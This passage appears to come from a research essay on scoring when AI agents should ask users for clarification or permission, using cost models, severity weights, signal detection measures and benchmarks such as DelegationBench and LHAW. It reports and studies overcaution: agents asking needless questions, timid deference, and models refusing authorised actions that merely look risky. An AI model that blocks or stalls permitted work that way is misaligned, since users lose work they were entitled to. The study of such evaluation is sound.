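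The mistake is to treat the booking as something the agent is already free to do. *Rational Clarification* proves that free information can't make a well-reasoned decision worse on average, but the proof assumes that a question changes only what the agent knows, not which actions it can take. A confirmation can change those actions, because a yes allows the agent to do something it wasn't allowed to do before. If having the flight booked is worth $20 more to Mia Li than having no booking, the confirmation is worth about $19.96 (0.998 × $20), and almost all of that value comes from gaining permission to book rather than from learning what she wants.

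A designer could instead penalize the agent for acting without permission. With a penalty of $5, acting alone would lose $5.51 on average, so the agent would ask whenever a question cost less than that. This may be good enough for minor courtesies, but for anything that a rule or the user has reserved, the agent can oddly stop asking permission once the user's time becomes valuable enough. A surgeon may not want an alert about a flight during an operation, but the agent should then wait or leave the flight unbooked.

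Designers also need to keep the list of reserved actions short to avoid approval fatigue. The list should come from the user's instructions, the company's rules or the law, and the agent shouldn't add to it because it is uncertain. Once Mia Li has approved the exact flight, price and payment, the agent has all the permission it needs. A second "are you sure?" is an ordinary question worth 51 cents, so the agent shouldn't ask it when asking costs $1.

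## Whether one fixed price can tell sound deference from timid asking

Evaluators who subtract the same price for every question hope that an agent which asks for good reason will outscore one that asks out of timidity. For that to happen, four things need to be true:

- interruptions all burden the user about equally;
- failures all cost about the same, or the score counts each one at what it costs;
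- the agent knows the price of a question and the stakes of the task;
- agents that defer when they should end up with different scores from timid ones.

The claim about scores is the easiest to check, because it only takes arithmetic.

### Four agents and one hundred tasks

Suppose an assistant handles 100 tasks. A mistake loses the user $2 in 90 of them and $1,000 in the other 10. In every task, the agent's best guess has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A question costs the user $1 of time and attention, and the answer always settles the doubt. (This is an illustration, and all the figures are invented.)

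An agent that acts without asking loses an average of 20 cents in a cheap task and $100 in a costly one, so it should ask only in the costly tasks. Agent A does this, while Agent B asks just as often but in 10 of the cheap tasks. Agent C always asks, and Agent D never does. The table shows each agent's expected loss, including the cost of its questions, and its score out of 100 when the evaluator deducts a fixed fraction of one completed task for each question.

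| Agent | Asks in | Tasks passed | Score at price 0.05 | Score at price 0.1 | Score at price 0.2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 costly tasks | 91 | 90.5 | 90 | 89 | $28 |
| B | 10 cheap tasks | 91 | 90.5 | 90 | 89 | $1,026 |
| C | All tasks | 100 | 95 | 90 | 80 | $100 |
| D | No tasks | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | $1,018 |

A and B tie at every price, although the user loses almost $1,000 more with B. C leads at any price below 0.1, and D leads at any price above it. All four tie at exactly 0.1, so A never ranks first alone.

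This happens because asking a question raises the chance of passing from 90 to 100 per cent on any task. At a price of *p*, an agent that asks *n* questions scores 90 + *n*(0.1 − *p*), so at a given price its score depends only on how many questions it asks. A developer who tuned an agent to this score would end up with C or D, depending on the price.

Reporting success and burden separately, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids choosing a price but still can't distinguish A from B, because both pass the same number of tasks and ask the same number of questions. An added penalty for avoidable questions wouldn't distinguish them either if only the user has the answers.

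If the price stays at $1 per question but failures are measured in dollars, the score becomes the expected loss in the last column, and A wins easily. A comes first at any price between 20 cents and $100, so the price doesn't need to be accurate. The problem is therefore in treating all failures alike, not in the fixed price. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, at the same price per question.

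A pass rate can still lead to the right choice if the agent happens to be least certain in the costly tasks. If A's chance of error were 30 per cent in those tasks and 10 per cent in the others, any price between 0.1 and 0.3 would rank it first. But agents may well be more accurate in costly tasks, perhaps because developers have tested them more thoroughly there. If the chance of error in those tasks were 5 per cent, the highest-scoring policy at a price of 0.07 would ask only in the 90 cheap tasks. That policy would lose the user $590 on average, compared with A's $28.

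### Grading failures by severity

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also object that average success rates don't distinguish a harmless formatting error from deleting files. They grade violations of safety rules as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. To calculate their safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those violations, then subtract the result from 1.

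Even a crude scale that counts a cheap failure as 0.25 and a costly one as 1 can help, since A would come first at any price per question between 0.025 and 0.1. But the evaluator would have to choose a price in that range, and the true price on this scale is only 0.001 ($1 ÷ $1,000). At that price C would win, because the scale treats a $2 mistake as a quarter as bad as a $1,000 one.

Some evaluators grade the severity of failures but leave most of that detail out of the headline score. *Inquesto Score* (2026), a test protocol for voice agents, assigns each type of failure a grade from 1 to 5 in advance. The score is the percentage of calls that achieve their goal with no failure of grade 3 or above. A reply that comes more than three seconds late is grade 3, so one slow reply lowers the score as much as a critical error.

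*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives both a severity-weighted and an unweighted score for coding models. Reporting both kinds of score would distinguish A from B. Each passes 91 per cent of tasks, but weighted by the dollars at stake, A would score 99.8 per cent and B 90.0 per cent.

Weights can also measure difficulty rather than harm. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computing infrastructure, gives each check a weight of (1 − *p*) + 0.1, where *p* is the fraction of recorded attempts that pass it. The hardest checks therefore count up to 11 times as much as the easiest. This helps distinguish strong agents from weak ones, but a check that most agents pass can still have high stakes. If 98 per cent of attempts left a backup intact, the check for an intact backup would have a weight of 0.12, however much damage the other 2 per cent did.

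A drawback of scoring by stakes is that a few tasks decide the result. D has a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten costly tasks right in a single run (0.9¹⁰). When it does, and has the same luck as A in the cheap tasks, it finishes $10 ahead because it didn't pay for any questions. An evaluator who runs the test only once could therefore easily conclude that reckless agents do better. Over five runs, the chance that D gets every costly task right falls to about half a per cent.

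Expected loss may also be the wrong measure for disasters. A one in 10,000 chance of losing a $1 million home has the same expected loss, $100, as acting alone in one of the costly tasks, but many people would accept far more than $100 worth of questions to avoid that risk. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent. They treat any decline in safety separately, so good results elsewhere can't offset it.

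### Interruptions that cost different amounts

The burden of an interruption depends heavily on what the user is doing, but a fixed price can still be fair on average. If every agent interrupts at typical moments, the price is too high for some questions and too low for others, and the errors roughly cancel out. They don't cancel out for an agent that chooses its moments well. If a question costs the user $4 during concentrated work and 50 cents during a break, an agent that waits for breaks imposes an eighth of the burden of one that interrupts concentrated work, but both receive the same penalty per question.

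The price also depends on which other agents are waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* estimates a "pairwise price of shared attention", the extra cost when two tasks share a person instead of each having that person to itself. If two tasks would cost 3 and 4 units separately but 9 together, the price of sharing is 2 units, which neither agent could work out from its own task. The paper's policy, which uses these prices, cost on average only 0.07 per cent more than the best possible policy.

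In the same model, an agent with other work to do may be right to ask early, since the answer can arrive while it works. An evaluator who looked only at the task with the missing detail might mistake this for timidity. Some companies already adjust for how busy their staff are. The paper gives the example of OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, where managers can respond to tight staffing by changing the rules that customer service agents follow for referring cases to staff.

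Fatigue is harder to fit into a fixed price, because it affects the user's answers as well as the burden. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a constant price per question is a simplification, and their method could use a price that rises with each question. But a rising price still wouldn't account for the user reading the hundredth question less carefully than the first. If C's constant questions led the user to miss half the mistakes, C's expected loss would rise from $100 to $609.

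### Whether agents act on the price and the stakes

A can do well only if it knows which ten tasks are costly. An agent that couldn't identify them would lose an average of $10.18 per task by acting alone, so it would be right to pay $1 to ask every time, exactly as C does. Before calling C timid, an evaluator therefore has to make sure that C could have known which tasks were costly.

Models don't reliably act on the price and the stakes even when evaluators state them in the prompt. Much of the evidence comes from tests that let a model decline to answer. Declining is similar to asking because in both cases the model accepts a known cost to avoid risking a mistake, although a model that declines doesn't learn anything.

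Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring only accuracy rewards guessing. They propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. Under their rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns *t*, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that the four leading models in the case study declined more often as *t* rose, but that all four scored worse than a model that always declined when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9.

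Moon then tested 12 versions of small open models and found that the prompt's wording mattered much more than the threshold. With *t* at 0.75, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the share, but lowered it by 0.8 points. An evaluator who saw only the 91 per cent might have concluded that the models were careful about the stakes. Agents that ask a lot of questions could likewise be responding to a prompt that tells them they can ask.

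The models also had trouble when they didn't need to judge their own knowledge. Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to submit it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it perfectly), the models averaged 0.04.

Larger models have shown similar problems. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure. The models barely changed how often they declined as the penalty rose, even though their stated confidence was often informative. When the researchers applied the correct threshold to that confidence, every model's score on a very hard exam improved. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's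 score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost 0.

A model can also be too bold under one scoring rule and too cautious under another. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested older models such as GPT-4o on hard science questions. When a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the models should always have declined, but they did so only 6 to 42 per cent of the time. When wrong answers carried no penalty, they still declined some questions. The same models declined 93 to 99 per cent of the time in a simple gamble with the first scoring rule, so they could do the reasoning when it was the whole task.

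Tests in which an agent can hand a decision to a person are closer to the problem of asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had models predict outcomes, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then either act on the prediction or escalate to a human. They told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. In some runs they also said that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes escalation the better choice whenever accuracy is below 75 per cent. The table shows how often two models made the better choice.

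| Information and reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy only, more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy and costs, more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped most when the model also had room to reason about them. Training Qwen on worked calculations then brought it to almost 100 per cent, even on a kind of decision it hadn't been trained on. But when the accuracy wasn't stated, the trained model made up a figure and fell to about 84 per cent. Models can evidently learn the arithmetic, but estimating their own chance of error is harder.

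Most of these models are small or no longer current, and newer ones may respond better, as Berant and colleagues found between two generations of Gemini. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a model that asks too often at a stated price is timid, because it may have failed to use the price.

### The same threshold for different reasons

Suppose a test shows that an agent asks whenever its chance of error is above 2 per cent. The right threshold is the cost of a question divided by the cost of a mistake, so 2 per cent is right if a question costs $1 and a mistake $50, and also if they cost 20 cents and $10, or $20 and $1,000. An evaluator who believes a question costs $3 and a mistake $50 would set the threshold at 6 per cent and call the agent timid for asking at 4 per cent. But the agent may have judged the cost of a mistake correctly and valued the user's time at $1, as some users would.

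Tests that let a model decline have the same ambiguity. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that any set of rewards for right, wrong and declined answers reduces to a single threshold. If the rewards are *r*, *w* and *d*, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above (*d* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*). Giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining sets the threshold at 50 per cent, as does giving 1, 0 and 0.5.

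DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also estimated the threshold each model uses when it isn't given the costs. This threshold is the stated accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. The last column shows how many times as costly as an escalation a mistake would have to be for that threshold to be right.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of a mistake, in escalations |
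|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |

GPT-5-nano escalates far more readily than GPT-5-mini, but that doesn't make it timid. A lender that loses 11 times as much from a bad decision as from a minute of an employee's time would want exactly this behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B is harder to defend. Its threshold implies that it would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right, which no stakes can justify as long as escalating costs anything. (The figure comes from extending a fitted line, so it is approximate.)

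Whether an agent should ask also depends on how reliable the user's answers are. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rule for deferring to an expert that adds the expected loss from the expert's mistakes to the cost of asking. With a $1 question and a $50 mistake, a user who answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time raises the chance of error above which the agent should ask from 2 to 7 per cent. An agent that seldom asks could therefore be underrating the stakes, overrating the burden of a question, or correctly allowing for a user who often answers carelessly.

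Total losses don't reveal the reason either, even when the evaluator measures them in dollars. Any of these three misjudgements would lead an agent to behave exactly like D and lose $1,018:

- it puts its chance of error at 0.05 per cent instead of 10 per cent;
- it thinks a mistake in the costly tasks would lose $5 instead of $1,000;
- it thinks a question costs the user $150 instead of $1.

Telling these agents the true stakes would fix only the one that underrated them, and improving their confidence estimates would fix only the overconfident one.

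A model's errors in estimating its own accuracy can also cancel out on average. GPT-5-mini's behaviour implied an average expected accuracy of 80 per cent, close to its actual 78 per cent. But the implied figure was 38 points too low in one set of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one set of decisions about toxic comments. The model would probably have escalated too many of the loans and too few of the comments, while its overall escalation rate looked sensible. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that a model's confidence was a poor guide to its threshold. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, greatly overrated its accuracy but still escalated most of the time.

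### Reasons to keep a fixed price

A fixed price is easy to understand and check. Anyone with an agent's pass rate and question count can calculate its score, and two laboratories that use the same price on the same tasks can compare results. Setting the price according to each task's stakes requires someone to judge those stakes, and people will disagree about many tasks.

Those judgements also give evaluators more room to influence the result. Someone who wanted D to look better could decide, after seeing the scores, that the ten costly tasks would lose only $50 each. D's expected loss would fall to $68, and it would move ahead of C. A single price is harder to change unnoticed afterwards, especially if the evaluator published it beforehand.

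But evaluators can also commit to stakes in advance. InfraBench's designers have frozen its weights and promise to announce any change as a new version of the scoring. They calculated the weights from the results of the agents in the paper, though, so freezing them protects later comparisons more than the original one. Zhang and colleagues used a better order, fixing the weights in their user-attention cost before collecting any human judgements.

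A fixed price and a pass rate work well when the stakes are similar, and can work when the stakes vary a lot if the variation doesn't change whether the agent should ask. With a 10 per cent chance of error and a $1 question, asking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than $10. If the stakes ranged from $20 to $500, the agent should ask in every task, and any price below 0.1 would give it the right incentive. The method fails in the four-agent example because the stakes fall on both sides of $10.

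A fixed price also identifies agents whose questions bring no benefit. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question per task. Across 296 tasks, the share of runs with a question rose from 38 to 100 per cent, and the average number of steps rose from 28.1 to 37.6. Average task completion went from 43.4 to 42.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Any reasonable price per question would rank the unforced agent higher, whatever the stakes.

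A fixed price is probably good enough for a service that handles many similar requests, such as seat changes, but it is a poor choice for a general assistant that might order milk in one task and move someone's savings in the next.

### Raising the reward or lowering the price

An evaluator who wants an agent to ask more readily in high-stakes tasks can either raise the reward for success in those tasks or lower the penalty for each question. Within a single task, both methods lead to the same decision, because only the ratio of the penalty for a question to the loss from a mistake matters.

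But the totals can differ greatly. Suppose each task is worth 1 point and the price of a question, in points, is $1 divided by the stakes. A question then takes away 0.5 points when $2 is at stake and 0.001 points when $1,000 is at stake.

| Agent | Expected loss when stakes are in the reward | Score when stakes are in the price |
|---|---|---|
| A | $28 | 90.99 |
| B | $1,026 | 86.00 |
| C | $100 | 54.99 |
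| D | $1,018 | 90.00 |

Both methods rank A first. But when the price of a question depends on the stakes, D ranks second, less than a point behind, although it loses the user 36 times as much money as A. C ranks last, although it loses only a tenth as much as D. Lowering the price reduces the penalty for asking in a high-stakes task, but a $1,000 mistake still lowers the score as much as a $2 mistake.

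If every task is scored out of one point and the price of a question is adjusted for the stakes, the agent has little reason to choose the more important question when the user has time for only one. With a $1 question and a 10 per cent chance of error, asking saves a net $99 in a $1,000 task and $9 in a $100 task. When the $1 is instead counted as a fraction of each task's value, the gains are 0.099 and 0.09 points.

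Lowering the price keeps every task on the same scale, which may be convenient for training an agent on one task at a time. But all agents sometimes make the wrong decision, so evaluators comparing them should put the stakes in the reward and use the price only for the burden on the user.

That burden may really be lower in some important tasks. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, suggests that they wanted confirmation more because an action was irreversible or visible to other people than because the stakes were high. The task that the researchers presented as having the highest stakes got ratings similar to those of the low-stakes tasks. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't establish which difference mattered. But if people don't mind a question before an email goes out in their name, a lower price for that question would be accurate, and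 evaluators could measure it by asking them.

### Who should set the stakes

An agent has to estimate the stakes to act, but evaluators shouldn't use its estimates to score it. Otherwise, an agent could justify never asking by rating every mistake as trivial, or asking constantly by rating every mistake as a disaster.

Benchmark designers are best placed to set the stakes for a test, and they should do so before running any agents. Some losses are easy to look up, such as the $152 an airline customer loses by paying with the wrong certificate. For losses with no obvious price, designers could assign severity grades, publish the number attached to each grade, and check whether reasonable changes to those numbers alter the agents' ranking.

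In everyday use, people should be able to set the stakes for losses that fall on them, since one traveller may care much more about an aisle seat than another. They shouldn't have the same freedom with losses that fall on others, because a user in a hurry might see little harm in cancelling a colleague's meeting. For those losses, an employer or service provider could set a minimum that the user can raise but not lower.

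Designers also influence the result by choosing how many costly tasks to include. Dong and colleagues' combined scores appear to count ten animal games for every diagnosis, which gives the two kinds of task equal weight overall. In the four-agent example, one task in ten is costly, and always asking is far better than never asking. If only one task in 1,000 were costly, never asking would lose about $300 over 1,000 tasks and always asking would lose $1,000. A test with many costly tasks will therefore favour cautious agents, even if their users would rarely face such tasks.

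## Tests that separate judgement from caution

An evaluator who weights each mistake by how much it harms the user can see which agent serves its user best, but not why the others do worse. An agent may be unable to tell which tasks call for a question, or it may tell them apart well but ask too readily or too seldom. Developers need to know which fault their agent has, because a new prompt can often make an agent more or less willing to ask but is less likely to improve its judgement.

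### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s to study how well people pick out faint signals, separates the two faults. An evaluator needs two rates: *H*, how often the agent asks when a task needs a question, and *F*, how often it asks when a task doesn't. The theory treats the agent as having an impression of how much it needs to ask, and as asking whenever that impression is strong enough. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width in both kinds of task, then

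sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bias = [z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

Here z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity measures how well the agent tells the cases apart, and is 0 if it asks equally often in both. Bias measures its readiness to ask, with positive numbers for agents that lean towards asking. (Textbooks usually give bias the opposite sign.)

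Take three invented agents called Eager, Even and Sharp.

| Agent | Asks when needed | Asks when not needed | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| Even | 74% | 26% | 1.29 | 0 |
| Sharp | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

Eager and Even have almost the same judgement, and Even would behave like Eager if it asked more readily. Eager and Sharp would look identical in a test where every task needed a question.

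Whether Eager or Even is better depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose half of 100 tasks need a question, each question costs the user $1, and acting without a needed answer costs *L* dollars. Eager asks 70 questions and fails to ask 5 that were needed, for a total cost of 70 + 5*L* dollars. Even asks 50 and fails to ask 13, for a total of 50 + 13*L*. Even is therefore better when a mistake costs less than $2.50, and Eager is better when it costs more. Sharp costs 50 + 5*L*, which is less than either for any positive *L*.

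An agent with sensitivity *s* does best with a bias of

(1/*s*) × ln[ *m*/(1 − *m*) × (*L* − *c*)/*c* ]

where *m* is the share of tasks that need a question and *c* is the price of asking. This is the ask threshold of *c*/*L* again, rewritten for an agent with an imperfect sense of when it is about to go wrong. The table gives the best asking rates when half the tasks need a question and a question costs $1.

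| Loss from a mistake | Sensitivity 1.28: needed / not needed | Sensitivity 2.56: needed / not needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | 33% / 4% | 77% / 3% |
| $2 | 74% / 26% | 90% / 10% |
| $5 | 96% / 67% | 97% / 23% |
| $20 | 99.8% / 95% | 99% / 45% |

When a mistake costs $20, an agent with Eager's judgement should ask a question in 95 per cent of the tasks that don't need one. It would look very timid, but its fault is poor sensitivity, and making it ask less would cost its users money. An agent is timid when it is more biased towards asking than the stakes justify. If an agent with Sharp's judgement asks in 45 per cent of the tasks that don't need a question, it is right to do so when a mistake costs $20 but timid when a mistake costs $2. A test with only one level of stakes therefore can't identify timidity.

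The best bias also depends on how often requests are incomplete. If only one task in ten needed a question, an agent with Eager's judgement should ask in 48 per cent of the tasks that don't need one at $20, rather than 95 per cent. Developers who tune an agent on a benchmark full of incomplete requests will probably make it ask too many questions in ordinary use.

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people tended to seek clarification in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss.

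### The same task with and without a gap

Many tests measure only *H*. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 search questions that an agent can't reliably answer without consulting the user. GPT-4o-mini spent 74 per cent of its rounds asking and answered 7 per cent of the questions correctly, about the same as GLM-4.5, which almost never asked. Forcing a model to ask before answering raised accuracy from 14 to 40 per cent. These results show that models ask too little or ask badly on such questions. But since every question needs interaction, the test can't show whether a model that asks more has better judgement or just asks more readily.

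Paired tasks measure both how often an agent asks when it needs to and how often it asks when it doesn't. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) takes complete data science tasks and makes an ambiguous copy of each. In one original task, the agent is instructed to predict the "count" column in bicycle rental data. The copy renames that column "val_1", adds a plausible decoy called "val_2", and changes the target named in the instruction to "value". The agent may ask one question of under 50 words before it starts modelling. It should ask when given the copy but not when given the original.

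When its prompt discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions in 94 per cent of the ambiguous tasks and none of the complete ones, across the 51 pairs with an unclear target. A rate of 0 makes sensitivity infinite, so evaluators usually add half a case to each count. With that correction, the model's sensitivity is about 3.8, assuming it attempted all the pairs.

The agents didn't show that judgement with every kind of missing information. In another 61 pairs, the ambiguous version left out the scoring measure, making it unclear, for example, whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels. With the cautious prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about the measure, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5 per cent of the ambiguous tasks. A prompt that encouraged questions led to many more useful questions, but also many needless ones. On complete tasks with a clear target, 88 per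 cent of Haiku's questions were about style. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that prompt wording changes how readily agents ask but doesn't give them a reliable sense of when they should.

A combined score such as F1 can hide the difference between judgement and caution. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching, they fail at asking* describes DiscoBench, a search benchmark in which a hint to watch for ambiguity raised models' average F1 for detecting it from 45.3 to 64.9 per cent. Their average accuracy rose only from 28.6 to 33.7 per cent. The rise in F1 need not reflect better judgement. In the table of best asking rates, an agent's F1 rises from 48 per cent in the $1.25 row to 74 per cent in the $2 row, although its sensitivity stays at 1.28.

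*CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask for clarification, comes closer to reporting how often an agent asks about vague instructions and how often it asks about clear ones. Its agent asked about 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and made the right decision on 83.95 per cent of all instructions, vague and clear. The second figure depends on the mix of the two, so it would be simpler to report how often the agent asked about clear instructions.

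### Three classes of gap

Removing a detail doesn't always create a need to ask. *LHAW* therefore sorts its gaps by how agents did without asking. A gap is critical if every run failed, divergent if the results were mixed, and harmless if agents reliably worked out the missing detail. *LHAW* also discards edits that create a different task. For example, deleting the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request for all users, and an agent that fulfilled it would fail the original check.

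The classes of gap predict fairly well where questions help. On tasks using many software tools, access to a user raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 14 to 76 per cent for critical gaps and from 53 to 63 per cent for divergent ones. For harmless gaps, the rate fell from 95 to 85 per cent, a difference of two tasks.

GPT-5.2 was much worse at telling critical gaps from harmless ones. In office tasks, it asked in 74 per cent of runs with a critical gap and 58 per cent of runs with a harmless one. Its sensitivity was only about 0.4, although it asked in critical cases as often as Even does. When told to plan first, it asked more often in harmless runs (88 per cent) than in critical ones (77 per cent). Only 15 office tasks had a harmless gap, and the prompt's warning that information might be missing probably raised both rates.

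How a gap is classified also depends partly on the agents whose runs were used to classify it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45 per cent of the supposedly critical coding tasks in at least one of three attempts without asking. To measure its judgement fairly, evaluators would need to reclassify the gaps using Sonnet's own runs.

### Changing the user's availability

*LHAW* also reports results by class of gap for its test with the waiting supervisor and the busy executive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.99 questions per run when the gap was critical and the user was the supervisor, and 0.22 when the gap was harmless and the user was the executive. The averages for divergent gaps, and for a third user who was working but available, fell in between.

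This is the right pattern, since the agent asked most when the answer mattered most and the user was least busy. But the two extremes differ in both the missing information and the user, so the drop in questions doesn't show how much each contributed. The prompts also changed more than how busy the user was. The supervisor prompt included "Do not guess", and the executive prompt told the agent to interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, which practically states the rule for when to ask. A cleaner test would change only a sentence about how busy the user is.

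Over 300 runs, the agent asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124, and the extra questions raised its average progress by 8.9 points. That is about 19 points for each extra question. Some of the questions it didn't ask the executive were evidently valuable, so a user would have to value their time very highly to prefer the agent that asked fewer.

### Raising the stakes

To test whether an agent's bias shifts as it should, an evaluation can change the stakes and hold the rest of the task constant. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) does this with matched pairs of short scenarios. Each of its 156 scenarios has an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model can act, request permission, request a missing fact or refuse. There are 48 pairs, 12 for each of four features: the stakes, whether the action is reversible, whether other people will see the result,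 and whether the user requested it. In one pair, the proposed action is either moving an image to the bin, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or deleting it permanently.

Three computer science students judged what the agent should do. The study reports how often each model acted when most of the students wouldn't have, and how often it didn't act when most would have. These are the two rates needed for signal detection analysis. The last column below shows how much less often the model acted in the high-stakes version of a pair.

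| Model | Held back when the students would | Held back when they wouldn't | Sensitivity | Bias | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.8% | 29.0% | 1.39 | +0.14 | 0 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.7% | 23.5% | 1.39 | −0.03 | 15.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 20.0% | 1.19 | −0.25 | 46.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 19.4% | 0.74 | −0.49 | 41.7 points |
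| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.2% | 25.8% | 0.43 | −0.44 | 53.3 points |

The two Gemini models have the same sensitivity, but Flash-Lite is slightly more inclined to hold back. Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model, yet its decisions didn't change in any of the 12 stakes pairs. GPT-OSS-20B responded strongly to the stakes but judged poorly when to hold back. An evaluator who reported only agreement, or only the response to stakes, would miss one of these problems.

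The figures are rough. Holding back includes refusals and requests for facts as well as requests for permission, so the second rate overstates needless asking. Of the 24 pairs that vary stakes or reversibility, 13 also change something else. In the stakes pairs that change nothing else, the effect falls to 12.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rises to 76.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. With only twelve tasks, an agent that truly asks half the time will usually score anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent.

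Needless caution is easy to overlook without a test of this kind. AgentBoundary, another 2026 benchmark, which Pochampally cites, varies how risky an action looks and whether the agent has permission to take it. In its tests, models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that merely looked risky.

Stakes, reversibility and visibility need separate tests because people may treat them differently. *Assistant or Actor?* recommends varying reversibility and visibility independently while keeping stakes constant. In *DelegationBench*, models acted 17 to 63 points less often when an action was irreversible, but visibility made almost no difference. If users want a confirmation request before an action that other people will see, these models seldom provide one.

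Tests also need to have the agent do the task, because its stated judgements can make it look far more cautious than it is when acting. Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5 per cent of cases when judging a proposed action, but it ended only 4.2 per cent of runs with a question when it had tools and could act. All ten models asked less when acting. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the prompt mentioned permission, so the cause is unclear.

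### Comparing agents at equal cost

An agent's asking rate doesn't show whether it asked the right questions. One way to test this is to compare agents that make equal demands on the user, which Zhang and colleagues do by mixing versions of an agent with different limits. Suppose a new agent asks one question every two sessions and earns 41 points, while an older one earns 36 when it asks none and 44 when it asks one per session. Using each version of the older agent half the time would average 40 points with the same number of questions, so the new agent is one point ahead. Evaluators can match agents on how much of the user's attention they take in the same way.

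How often an agent asks questions doesn't reliably show how much the questions help. In telecom support with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per session and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without questions, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher.

Comparing agents that ask the same number of questions still doesn't account for stakes. In the four-agent example, agents A and B ask equally often and pass the same number of tasks, so evaluators need to compare their losses on low-stakes and high-stakes tasks separately.

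### Needed facts and several prices

Agents can also score well on question quality by asking very few questions. In DiscoBench, 89.5 per cent of Qwen3.6 Max's questions led to progress, but it asked about one question every 14 tasks and missed most of the ambiguity. Evaluators should therefore report question quality alongside recall, the share of needed facts that the agent obtained.

In the online shop, Zhang and colleagues hid an average of 7.1 requirements from the agent. Even with no limit on questions, agents obtained only 31.1 per cent of them. This figure may be slightly low, because the automatic check looks for literal matches and found 69 of 73 disclosed facts in a sample. Too few answers were a bigger problem than too many questions. Neither the count nor the value score would have revealed this. Sessions with higher recall tended to earn more reward (a correlation of 0.30).

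It is also useful to test several penalties for taking up the user's attention. One way is to rescore the same conversations, which takes almost no extra work. Zhang and colleagues used eight penalties, from 1 to 100 reward points per unit of attention. Evaluators need to choose the range carefully, because at half of those penalties every model did worse with unlimited questions than with none. An average over all eight would mostly reward agents for not asking questions.

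Rescoring can't show whether an agent responds to the penalty for asking, so evaluators have to state each penalty and run the agent again, as Berant and colleagues did. Both asking rates should fall as the penalty rises, while sensitivity stays about the same. If sensitivity also falls, the agent is probably dropping the wrong questions.

### More than one simulated user

Whether a task needs a question depends partly on what the user will say unprompted. Asking for a budget looks wasteful if the user was about to mention one, but sensible otherwise. How much an agent learns from each question also depends on the user. InteractComp's simulated user can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know", whereas the shopper in Zhang and colleagues' test can state several requirements at once, so the same agent would need many more questions with InteractComp's user.

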